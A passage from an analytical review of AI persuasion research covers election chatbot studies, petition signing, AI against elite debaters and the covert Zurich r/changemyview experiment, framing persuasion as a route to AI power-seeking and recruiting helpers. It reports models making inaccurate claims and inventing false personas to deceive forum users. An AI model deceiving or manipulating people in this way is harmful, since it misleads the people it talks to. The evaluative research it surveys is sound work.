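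The largest shift was among about 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Chatbots supporting a candidate already on the participant's side had only a slight effect.

As in the British experiments, facts mattered to persuasion, and the chatbots became much less persuasive when the researchers barred them from using any. Most claims were accurate, but the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, despite the instruction to stick to facts. Rand thinks the models probably reproduce a pattern in the online text they learned from.

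Waldron also reports that the pro-Harris effect was about four times that of traditional adverts tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections. That would put the effect of an advert at roughly 1 point, and Vargiu and Nai likewise estimate that political advertising changes vote choices by less than 1 percentage point. But the fourfold figure uses the larger of the two American results, and the pro-Trump chatbot was only about one and a half times as effective as an advert. The comparison also measures only the effect on people who receive the message, and a campaign can show an advert to millions of people who would never agree to discuss the election with its chatbot.

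### Why 10 points is not 10% of people

Imagine four towns of 100 people, each considering a new tram line. Residents rate the idea from 0 to 100, and anyone who rates it above 50 would vote for it. After the residents talk to a chatbot, the average rating in every town rises by 10 points.

| Town | Ratings before | Ratings after | Votes in favour, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 100 people at 45 | 100 at 55 | 0, then 100 |
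| Birley | 50 at 20, 50 at 80 | 50 at 30, 50 at 90 | 50, then 50 |
| Corton | 45 at 25, 10 at 45, 45 at 75 | 45 at 35, 10 at 55, 45 at 85 | 45, then 55 |
| Denholm | 50 at 30, 50 at 70 | 50 at 30, 50 at 90 | 50, then 50 |

Every resident of Ashby and Birley moved by the same amount, but everyone in Ashby changed sides and nobody in Birley did. In Denholm, the chatbot only made supporters keener and had no effect on opponents. Corton is the only town where a 10-point shift meant that 10% of people changed sides, which reversed the result of the vote.

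When everyone moves up by the same number of points, d, the share who cross the midpoint is:

share changing sides = F(50) − F(50 − d)

Here F(x) is the share of people who started below x. The result depends on how many people were already within d points of changing their minds, so knowing the attitude shift isn't enough to work out how many votes moved. A reader also needs the starting distribution or the answers to a separate question about voting.

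Lin and colleagues did ask about voting. In The Star's *Studies: AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), Rand says that about one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland, and about one in 25 in the United States, switched when asked how they would vote that day. These shares are close to the shifts of 10 and 3.9 points, but the two measures may not match in the next election. Rand also notes that intending to vote for someone isn't the same as voting for them.

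The measured effect also depends on where participants start. In the British experiments, the average condition moved participants overall by 9.4 points and those who initially disagreed by 15.2, so a headline could accurately report either figure for the same chatbot. Someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can rise by at most 5 points, so a study with many existing supporters will tend to report a smaller average.

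### What might distort the result

Random assignment and a control group handle the most common problems. The reversed slider helps with participants who agree with whatever they read, because agreeing that a policy is a bad idea lowers their score. Hackenburg and colleagues also reweighted their main results to match the British population by age, sex and education, and filled in missing answers for people who dropped out by assuming their views hadn't changed. Neither step changed the conclusions.

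Paying participants for their attention is a bigger problem, and all of these designs do it. The British participants had to pass a short writing test to take part, and knew they were being paid. They carried on well past the required two exchanges, so the conversations seem to have held their interest. But Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would keep up such conversations voluntarily, and call this a critical bottleneck for persuasion outside a survey.

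The shifts may also come disproportionately from weakly held views. For their first ten issues, the researchers deliberately chose policies with moderate public support, to leave room for movement in both directions. One was whether to build on car parks in the green belt, which many participants had probably never thought much about. The election results fit this explanation, since people moved most on the psychedelics measure and least on the contest between Trump and Harris. People who knew less about politics were also the most persuadable. Still, weak views can't explain all of the movement, because 10 points is a lot for a national election, and some likely Trump voters moved as well.

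A participant might also report a change of mind to please the researcher. After rating a policy, talking for nine minutes with a chatbot that praises it, and seeing the same sliders again, they can easily guess which answer would count as a success. In the election experiments, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence: Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025). A control conversation about cats gives no such hint, so comparing the two groups can't separate real persuasion from politeness.

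But politeness doesn't easily explain the differences between persuaders. Participants who talked to the March 2025 GPT-4o had as much reason to please the researchers as those who talked to the August 2024 version, yet they moved over 3 points further. The differences between models and between instructions are therefore more reliable than the full 9 to 12 points. Some of the shift also remained in follow-up surveys a month later, when participants had less reason to pretend.

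Finally, the British participants heard only one side of each question, and most of the 707 questions had no active campaign at the time. Lin and colleagues partly addressed this by running their experiments during real elections, when participants were also hearing from the parties, and they found their smallest effects in the most heavily fought contest. But even there, no opponent joined the conversation to answer the chatbot. Vargiu and Nai point out that in ordinary political life, contrasting messages compete for attention and people can avoid sources they dislike.

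Most of these distortions would make the measured effect larger than the real one, but other features of the experiments would make it smaller. The models are now old, had little information about the participants, and talked with strangers for at most ten exchanges.

### From changing a rating to taking action

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI can also change what people do. It uses real petitions from British campaign groups on subjects such as child poverty, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. The paper reports 17,950 responses from 14,779 adults in two experiments, and the second used models as recent as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

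After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could open the petition, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates, and sign. The researchers counted only those who completed every step. Compared with a neutral conversation, a persuasive one raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These are percentages of people, so the second result means that about 20 more people signed for every 100 who talked to a persuasive AI.

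The conversations that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither differed significantly from zero, but with so few data points, a moderate correlation could easily go undetected. By a standard approximation, the first result is compatible with correlations from about −0.47 to 0.55, and the second with correlations from about −0.60 to 0.79.

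The comparison between strategies is more convincing. Of the eight strategies, giving people facts about the issue changed attitudes the most but increased signatures the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and letting the AI combine all the strategies added 23.7. Participants said they learned more from the more informative versions of the AI, which also changed attitudes more but collected no more signatures. An evaluation that ranked these strategies by attitude change would therefore have put the one that added the fewest signatures first.

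A further analysis suggests why. The AI changed attitudes mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, but it increased signing mainly among people who already had. Much of its effect therefore came from getting sympathisers to act, which requires no change of mind and would barely show up on a rating scale. Attitude experiments could underestimate an AI's ability to recruit helpers, since it could look for people who already shared its stated cause.

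The petition results have some of the same weaknesses as the ratings. Participants were still paid, and some may have signed because a researcher's website invited them to. Hackenburg and colleagues also describe the actions as relatively undemanding, unlike the rule-breaking or crime that some paths to power would require.

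## Judging claims that AI persuades as well as people or better

An AI can beat, match or lose to humans at persuasion depending on which people researchers recruit and under what conditions, so "human level" means little without those details. A negotiator who is excellent in person may type slowly, and a survey worker paid a flat fee has less reason to try than a debater competing for £1,000.

These claims also depend on what a study measures. In *This House Debates AI*, researchers entered Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, in 100 formal debates against 20 experienced debaters, with five people rating each debate. The model won 51.2% of its debates and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters. That is a good result for skill in argument, but a rater can award a debate to one side without changing their own beliefs.

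### What "superhuman" would mean

Linch sorts persuasive ability into four rough levels: the median person, the median professional at a given task, the best humans at each task, and the "genuinely superhuman". Linch places current AI between the first two. The experiments alone would support a higher rating, but Linch also counts building relationships, holding attention and inventing ideologies as persuasion, and gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have changed in the world.

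Other writers use "superhuman" more freely. Tadepalli calls frontier AIs superhuman at persuasion "on paper". Hackenburg (2026) previewed new experiments in a Cambridge talk, *Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion?*, subtitled "The Science of Superhuman Persuasion". The AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped run those experiments, is more careful, writing in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) that AI can outperform human experts at changing people's views "in short text conversations". That wording fits the evidence best, because outperforming experts in this setting doesn't show that AI is superhuman at persuasion in general.

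### Earlier comparisons

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 Americans held short written debates with each other or with GPT-4. A computer assigned the sides at random, and everyone earned a flat fee. Some opponents also received a short profile of the participant, with details such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had the profile, the odds that a participant came to agree more with their opponent were 81% higher than with a human opponent who had no profile. Odds of 1.81 to 1 mean GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time, leaving out ties. Without the profile, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could easily have been chance.

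The result, which became a standard example of the power of personal data, is weaker evidence than it first appeared. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error, after which the difference between GPT-4 with and without the profile was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.07). The human opponents were also easy to beat. In every condition except GPT-4 with the profile, participants tended to move towards the side they had been told to argue, so on average the human opponents didn't persuade them.

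*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), often cited under Philipp Schoenegger's name, compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders in a quiz. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting, which was sometimes wrong. Quiz takers chose the promoted answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% of the time with a human.

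Those percentages include many answers that people would have chosen anyway, so accuracy is more informative. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. When the persuader promoted wrong answers, accuracy fell to 62.4% with a human and 55.1% with Claude, drops of about 8 and 15 percentage points. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 did not differ significantly from the human persuaders overall, but it was better at promoting wrong answers.

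Claude's lead also shrank with use, starting at about 13 points on the first question and falling by about a point with each further question. Quiz takers went along with Claude 60.5% of the time after confidently rejecting one of its wrong answers, down from 72.6%. They did not lose trust in human persuaders this way.

*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) compared three ways of moving Americans towards the middle of a seven-point scale on immigration: a chat with GPT-4o, a chat with a person who could earn a $1 bonus, and a page of text. All three drew on the same list of arguments, and their effects did not differ significantly. Every group received some form of persuasion, so some of the movement may have happened anyway. But the comparison suggests that a conversation, with a human or an AI, may add little to a good list of arguments that the reader can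 see in full.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants. AI's average advantage over humans was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, that is half a point, with an interval from about −1 to 2.

Although the average difference between AI and humans was near zero, results varied across studies, and by the usual measure about three-quarters of that variation reflected real differences between the studies. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but most were old and most results came from single messages, so the average is best read as describing older models writing one-off messages. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed model, format and subject together, AI did much better in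 conversations than in single messages, which Tadepalli uses to explain why newer studies find AI ahead. But that analysis estimated five effects from only 12 results, and it also implied that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did better against humans than GPT-4 did, which is hard to believe.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues' study, run between October 2025 and May 2026, is by far the most demanding comparison so far. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The first three used ten British policy questions, and participants did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, all instructed to rely on information.

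The human persuaders included ordinary survey workers, talented amateurs and expert debaters. The researchers chose the amateurs by holding a four-round tournament among 1,154 people and keeping roughly the top tenth. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had won a world championship. The debaters voted on which policy positions everyone would argue for.

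| Human persuaders | Preparation | Pay and prizes | Attitude shift (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | £12 an hour, £10 for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | 3 hours of live practice | £24 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, bonus for each conversation | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week ahead | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
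| 56 elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of live practice | £30 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, bonus for each conversation | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours with the coaching tool | As before | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The first four leads are the gaps between each group and the average AI result across three experiments. The last is the gap between the coached debaters and the AI in their own experiment. Measured that way, the debaters trailed the AI by 6.0 points before coaching.

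The coaching let debaters chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their past conversations had shifted the other person's view, and find out what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by about 1 point, which could be chance.

AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders. The best of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was 4 points below the AI average. However, each debater held only about 18 conversations, too few to measure one person precisely, so the statistical model pulled individual estimates towards the group average. The study is therefore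 strong evidence that AI beats elite debaters as a group at this task, but weaker evidence that no living debater could match it.

The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus, or about 21p a person, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6%, or about 7p. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more.

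The researchers summarise this as AI being more than three times as effective. That ratio is uncertain, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly lie between 1.5% and 11.6% of the bonus. Linch objects that the headline overstates the result, since giving away part of an unexpected pound may have little in common with real decisions to donate. The canvassers also had to type, though their job is to persuade people by talking. Even so, the experiment is evidence against an obvious objection to the other three, that AI can change ratings but not behaviour.

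### Why the AI won

Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and spent about 95 seconds on each. The AI wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. To test whether these differences explained the gap, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that was instructed to write about as much as a debater and waited about as long before replying. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

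Participants' opinions of the AI support the same conclusion. With the constraint, they rated the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower out of 100. They rated how well it understood them about 7 points lower, and it seemed more human to them.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the advantage mainly to the number of fact-checkable claims made per conversation. The unconstrained AI made about 37 and the constrained AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive impact. The relationship is logarithmic, so going from 5 claims to 10 predicts as large a gain as going from 20 to 40.

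Accuracy made little difference. Counting only the accurate claims predicted persuasion less well (R² = 0.75) than counting all of them, and people were barely more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of the claims were false. The researchers don't know why more claims go with more persuasion. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a particular person cares about, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

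The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, so the coached debaters must have made between four and five. Yet they tied with an AI that made 12. Either their claims were better chosen, or they had some other advantage that made up for having fewer. The researchers also randomised the speed and length of the AI's messages, not the number of claims. The experiment shows that the combination of speed and length matters, but not which part of it is responsible.

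Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found a clearer exception in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They randomly gave models either a plain instruction to persuade or the instruction that had worked best in the earlier British experiments, which was to use information. For GPT-5, the information instruction cut the share of people won over from 20.4 points to 11.0. GPT-4.1, an earlier model, also did worse with it, while Claude and Grok did somewhat better. Across 4,790 conversations, those that relied more on named sources and numbers did not shift attitudes more.

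These findings are partly compatible with the British ones, because a model can make many claims without citing sources or giving figures. But they show that telling an AI to use more facts doesn't reliably make it more persuasive. In Chen and colleagues' data, urging people to act was the feature most strongly associated with attitude change, but a model may do that mainly when someone is already changing their mind.

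Persuading people through a large volume of claims is also harder when the conclusion is false and the AI has to be accurate. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. Models allowed to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Models told to give only accurate information were much worse at promoting conspiracies, presumably because they had few true claims to draw on. Making a model truthful may therefore protect people from AI persuasion more than making it less eloquent.

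### Differences between models, and comparisons with adverts

Chen and colleagues tested seven models on 19,145 people in the second half of 2025, using two American issues: a higher minimum wage, and cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. Their main measure was the share of people who took the chatbot's side, so their points are percentages of people. In the second experiment, which paired each participant with a chatbot that disagreed with them, the average effects were:

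- Claude Sonnet 4.5: 18.7 points
- GPT-5: 15.6 points
- Gemini 3: 14.7 points
- Grok 4: 11.8 points

The models ranked in the same order on both issues. The averages are uncertain, partly because every model did better arguing for the policies than against them, but the gap between Claude and Grok was clear on the minimum wage taken by itself. The instructions could reverse the ranking, and GPT-5 beat Claude with the plain instruction, so the ranking shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of the companies' models.

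The first experiment compared chatbots with campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds. On tuition, the chatbots had an effect of 20.3 points and the video 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots had an effect of 13.6 points. A technical fault had replaced the minimum wage video with a blank page, so the researchers estimated its effect at 5.9 points by adjusting a result from an earlier study. That study used an older Claude model and found no significant difference between AI and adverts.

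This comparison is useful to a campaign deciding how to spend its money, but it provides little evidence about human persuasive skill. The typical chatbot wrote 614 words in reply to what the participant said, while the person in the video spoke for a minute at most and couldn't respond to objections. It would be fairer to compare the chatbot with a volunteer who had time to talk.

### Whether an advantage in volume counts

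A sceptic could read the speed test as showing that AI wins by giving people more to read, not by understanding them better than a skilled human does. Salvi and colleagues' results fit this reading. They told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and without personal data it had no clear advantage over ordinary survey workers. If most of AI's advantage comes from volume, that advantage should shrink when the target won't read much. An engineer deciding whether to hand over a password may read only three lines, and a minister may see only a one-page summary that someone else wrote.

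Reading speed also limits how much an AI can gain by writing more. At its average length and number of replies, the AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, which takes around eight minutes to read at an ordinary speed. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so a faster AI could add little. Further gains in text chat would have to come from better content, where the AI had no measurable lead.

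Speed still counts as part of an AI's persuasive ability, because nobody outside an experiment will make it wait 92 seconds before each reply. Even when slowed to human pace, an AI matched champion debaters who had prepared for weeks, and it moved people about twice as far as random laypeople did. Few organisations can hire 56 elite debaters, but anyone with an account can run thousands of chats as persuasive as the coached debaters'. For shifting mass opinion or recruiting helpers, this easy access to persuasion at scale may matter more than whether the AI has any special insight.

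The experiment also slowed the human persuaders in some ways. To keep out text written by AI, Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, and the human persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. A real campaign worker can paste in prepared answers or use an AI to write them. Most of the AI's measured lead could disappear against a worker using the same AI.

Both readings are right, but about different paths to power. The sceptical reading applies best to a brief approach to a busy, well-advised person, and the other applies best to long text conversations with many willing people. Neither reading requires the effects to be permanent, and most of the AI's advantage had disappeared when the researchers surveyed the same people months later.

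### Human skills that nobody tested

Hackenburg and colleagues say that experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians might be more persuasive than the people they tested. Their study did not test negotiation, since the persuaders had nothing to offer in exchange for agreement.

The persuaders were also strangers with no record of giving good advice. The fall in trust that Liu and colleagues observed hints that an AI can lose credibility quickly. But their persuaders had to promote wrong answers about half the time, which an AI trying to keep someone's trust would avoid.

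Speech is another gap, since a canvasser can use tone, timing and a friendly face, but it may be smaller than it seems. Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than as text, and in which careful, non-judgmental listening on video calls did not increase persuasion. Those studies don't cover courtrooms or tense meetings, where a speaker's standing may matter more than their arguments.

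The experiments resemble leadership even less. A strike leader has to hold a group together when it meets resistance, but every participant in these studies decided alone. A computer also matched each persuader with someone who had agreed to talk, whereas an organiser or a spy has to work out whom to approach and give that person a reason to listen.

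## Judging a covert field test: the r/changemyview experiment

In the experiments described so far, participants knew they were in a study, and most were paid. An AI trying to gain influence would probably approach people who suspected nothing. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich tested this by secretly posting AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a debate forum on Reddit. The team reported that its comments changed people's views three to six times as often as human comments did. After a public outcry, it dropped its plans to publish, so the only available results are a short summary and a few totals. The size of the AI's lead depends heavily on how one counts them.

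### The forum and its deltas

The r/changemyview forum has 3.8 million members, according to *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025). A user posts an opinion that they accept may be flawed, for instance that teachers of shortage subjects should earn more, and invites others to argue against it. Every direct reply has to challenge some part of the opinion. If a comment changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta". Researchers like the forum because people there record their changes of mind in public, without pay.

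Posters award deltas for changes of view of very different sizes. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), which asks language models to predict who will earn a delta, counts both a total shift and a substantial adjustment of the original stance as a change of view. In the thread about teachers' pay that the Zurich team used as its example, the poster gave two deltas, neither of which required switching sides. One went to a commenter who had raised factors the poster had ignored, and the other came after the poster agreed that all teachers should be well paid.

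A delta also doesn't show how firmly the poster held the view, whether the change lasted or whether they acted on it. Some people may award one out of politeness, while others change their minds and never say so. Researchers therefore can't convert a delta rate into a shift in points on an attitude scale.

The rate also depends on what researchers count. Posts from the forum's first years drew about 50 comments each, according to *ARGUS* (2026), so even a poster who changes their mind will leave most comments without a delta. *Have You Been Convinced?* (2026) counted whole discussion threads instead. In a filtered archive of older discussions between people, it found deltas in 327 of 1,822 threads, or 18%, which is as high as the best result in the Zurich experiment.

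### How the team ran the experiment

*Can AI Change Your View?*, the team's anonymous summary of its preliminary results, describes this procedure:

1. A language model screened new posts and dropped any that required knowledge of events after 2023.
2. A computer randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the AI saw only the post. In the personalised condition, it also saw a profile of the poster. In the community condition, the AI was a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained further on comments that had earned deltas.
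3. For the personalised condition, another model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
4. The AI drafted 16 replies. The generic and personalised conditions used a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.
5. A model acting as judge compared the drafts in a knockout tournament until one remained.
6. A researcher checked the winning draft for harmful content, and an account posing as an ordinary user posted it after a random delay, typically of about 15 minutes.

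| Condition | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval | Percentile among all users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18.0% | 13% to 25% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12% to 23% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Community-style AI | 9.0% | 5% to 14% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human comments | 2.7% | 2% to 3% | – | – |

To get the percentiles, the team calculated the delta rate of every user who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. Experts were those who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. The personalised AI had a higher delta rate than about 98% of the experts.

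Profiling the posters added only 1.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and the large British experiments also found little benefit from personal information. Surprisingly, further training on successful comments seems to have made the AI less persuasive. But that condition used only GPT-4o while the others mixed three models, so the training may not be the cause.

The team wrote that the personalised AI's ranking was "critically approaching thresholds that experts associate with the emergence of existential AI risks", citing a Google DeepMind framework that grades AI systems by the share of skilled adults they outperform. A delta rate can't support that claim. The ranking compared the AI with hobbyists on one forum, and writing a good comment to a stranger who has asked for counterarguments is a small part of what any path to power would require.

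### What happens to the gap when deleted posts count

The AI commented on 1,061 posts, but the team analysed only 478 of them because the other 583 had since been deleted. Excluding the deleted posts could bias the result if deletion was related to persuasion. Posters who found the replies annoying may have been more likely to delete their posts than those who were persuaded. The remaining posts would then overstate how often the AI changed people's minds.

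If the three conditions were about equal in size, the figures in the summary give the AI an average rate of 14.6%, or about 70 deltas from 478 posts. If no deleted post had produced a delta, the AI's rate across all 1,061 posts would be about 6.6%, which is 2.4 times the human rate instead of 5.4 times.

That assumption is probably too harsh, judging by figures the team later gave on Reddit. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports them as 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, a rate of 7.7%. This rate is per comment and the 6.6% is per post, so the similar percentages don't confirm each other. The 137 deltas are also about twice the 70 used to calculate the 6.6%. Some of the extra deltas may have come from posts that later disappeared. If all of them did, the rate across the 1,061 posts would be 12.9%.

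| Way of counting | Deltas | Out of | Rate | Multiple of the human 2.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving posts only | about 70 | 478 posts | 14.6% | 5.4 |
| Deleted posts all count as failures | about 70 | 1,061 posts | 6.6% | 2.4 |
| All extra deltas came from deleted posts | 137 | 1,061 posts | 12.9% | 4.8 |
| Every comment the team reported | 137 | 1,783 comments | 7.7% | 2.8 |

Other extra deltas may have come from comments on further posts, since the experiment was still running when the team wrote its summary. The archive of AI comments that the moderators later released supports this. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, counted 1,532 comments there in 1,515 threads, far more threads than the 1,061 posts in the summary. The AI accounts therefore hardly ever commented twice in the same thread. None of the totals match exactly, and nobody can fully reconcile them without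 the team's data.

The count affects the AI's ranking even more than it affects the ratio. The community-style AI's 9.0% rate put it at the 89th percentile of all users and the 75th percentile of experts. A rate of 6.6% or 7.7% would rank lower, which would make the AI a good commenter but not an exceptional one.

One reason not to settle on the lowest figures, however, is that the team didn't report whether it had also left deleted posts out of the human rate. If it had, human comments on those posts should count as failures too. If deletion removed the same share of human comments as of AI comments, the human rate would drop to 1.2% and the AI would again be 5.4 times as successful.

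The other reason is that some of the AI's comments may have been invisible. Ho reports that the team told users it had started with 34 accounts and that Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks. A shadow-ban hides an account's comments from everyone else, so they can't earn deltas. If the 1,783 comments include hidden ones, more than 7.7% of the visible ones earned deltas.

These figures can support, at most, the claim that the AI's comments did somewhere between two and five times as well as the average human comment. Even the low end would be a real advantage, but the comparison is with an average comment, which may have taken two minutes to write.

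### Whether the comparison with humans was fair

The experiment randomised which kind of AI replied to a post, but not whether a human or an AI replied, so the comparison with humans is observational. Human users chose which posts to answer, and they may have preferred posts by stubborn users or on controversial topics. The team says its results held up after adjusting for how soon a comment appeared and were similar across topics, which deals with part of this problem. The team counted a human comment as successful if a delta appeared anywhere in the discussion below it, which probably raised the humans' measured success rate.

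Few human users write 16 drafts and hold a tournament between them. The 18% was achieved by a system of several models, a judge and a human checker, and one model writing one reply might have done worse. How much worse is unclear, though the reward model in the British experiments, which chose replies in a similar way, added little to the effect of the leading commercial models. The selection is only a minor flaw for judging misuse, because anyone running a covert campaign could do the same for very little money.

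The invented identities are a bigger problem. Accounts posed as a survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor, a former surrogate mother and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the archived comments and found that 43% claimed some such identity in the first person and 65% appealed to personal experience. Earlier research on the same forum found that most human comments claimed no authority of any kind.

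The prompts the team planned to use forbade the AI to lie about facts and real events but let it make up a persona with past experiences. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, argues that allowing this may undermine the whole comparison. The results might only show that debaters who invent personal stories are more persuasive than debaters who stick to their own lives, whether the writer is a human or an AI.

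I expect some of the human commenters invented things too, since the forum is anonymous. Some may also have used AI, as The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) points out. To separate the effect of lying from the effect of AI, the team would have needed a version of the AI that could not invent a past, and ideally some humans who were allowed to invent one. The archive can't be used to separate the two effects, because it doesn't show which condition each comment came from. Jaidka and Ahmed counted the AI's tactics but did not test which of them earned deltas.

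Linch draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Linch agrees that the experiment was unethical and unfair but thinks this makes it more realistic, because Linch expects anyone attempting a takeover to ignore ethical limits. Linch also notes that GPT-4o ranked much higher here than in OpenAI's offline test based on the same forum. The two rankings aren't directly comparable, though, because contractors scored OpenAI's test by rating arguments.

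Linch was more impressed by how easily the models lied than by the ranking. But the researchers had given them permission to make up personas. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the prompt for profiling users also falsely stated that those users had given informed consent. The comments are good evidence that models of that period would deceive people on behalf of an operator who set them up to do it, but much weaker evidence about what a model would choose to do by itself.

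Willison's objection is decisive if the experiment is meant to test whether AI argues better than people. But Linch is right that a ban on lying would have made it less useful for learning what an unscrupulous operator could achieve. Even for that purpose, the natural comparison is with humans who also lie, and the experiment had no such group. The AI's main advantage over a human liar may be that it takes less labor, since a small team could produce tailored life stories for more than a thousand strangers.

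### Who the posters were

Everyone the AI tried to persuade had asked for someone to change their view. This makes the success rate a poor guide to other settings, though it doesn't bias the comparison between AI and human comments, which faced the same kind of audience. The posters were more willing to change their minds than someone scrolling past a political argument, and far more willing than an official who suspects that somebody wants something from them. In this respect the forum was an easier setting than many paid surveys, which also recruit people who don't want to reconsider.

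False identities also work unusually well on the forum because nobody there can check whether a commenter works at a women's shelter, and politeness discourages asking. A bank or ministry can check by phoning the shelter. The experiment is therefore more informative about covert campaigns on public forums, or about finding sympathetic helpers online, than about deceiving people whose job includes verifying identities.

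According to the team, no user suggested that AI had written its comments. Reddit's automatic systems did catch some of the accounts and shadow-banned them, and a Reddit spokesperson told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*) that the company had identified most of the accounts before the team revealed them. The 13 surviving accounts posted only 10 to 15 comments a day, on a forum that receives about 7,000. An operation large enough to shift national opinion would have to post far more, which would give those systems much more to detect.

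### The disclosure and its aftermath

The team wrote to the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after finishing the experiment. The moderators told users on 26 April in a post, the CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025). They said they would have refused permission, and that the team had switched from the "values based arguments" in its ethics application to personalised ones without asking for a new review. They had already complained to the university and asked it to advise against publication.

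Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announced "formal legal demands" against the university and the researchers.

In its summary, the team says that the university's ethics committee approved the study. But by its own account, reported by 404 Media, the committee reviewed the plan in April 2024 and called it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not binding, and the team ignored at least the last part. After the moderators complained, the lead researcher received a formal warning. The university nevertheless judged the risks minimal and said that suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

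The researchers at first defended the secrecy as necessary because people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them. They then apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data. They have never been publicly named, and one of them told a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats, according to The Atlantic.

Responsibility for the experiment remained disputed. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that none of its staff or students were working on the project when it ran. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling but had not opened a formal investigation, partly because it was unclear whether to investigate the university or individuals.

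### What the affair did to covert field research

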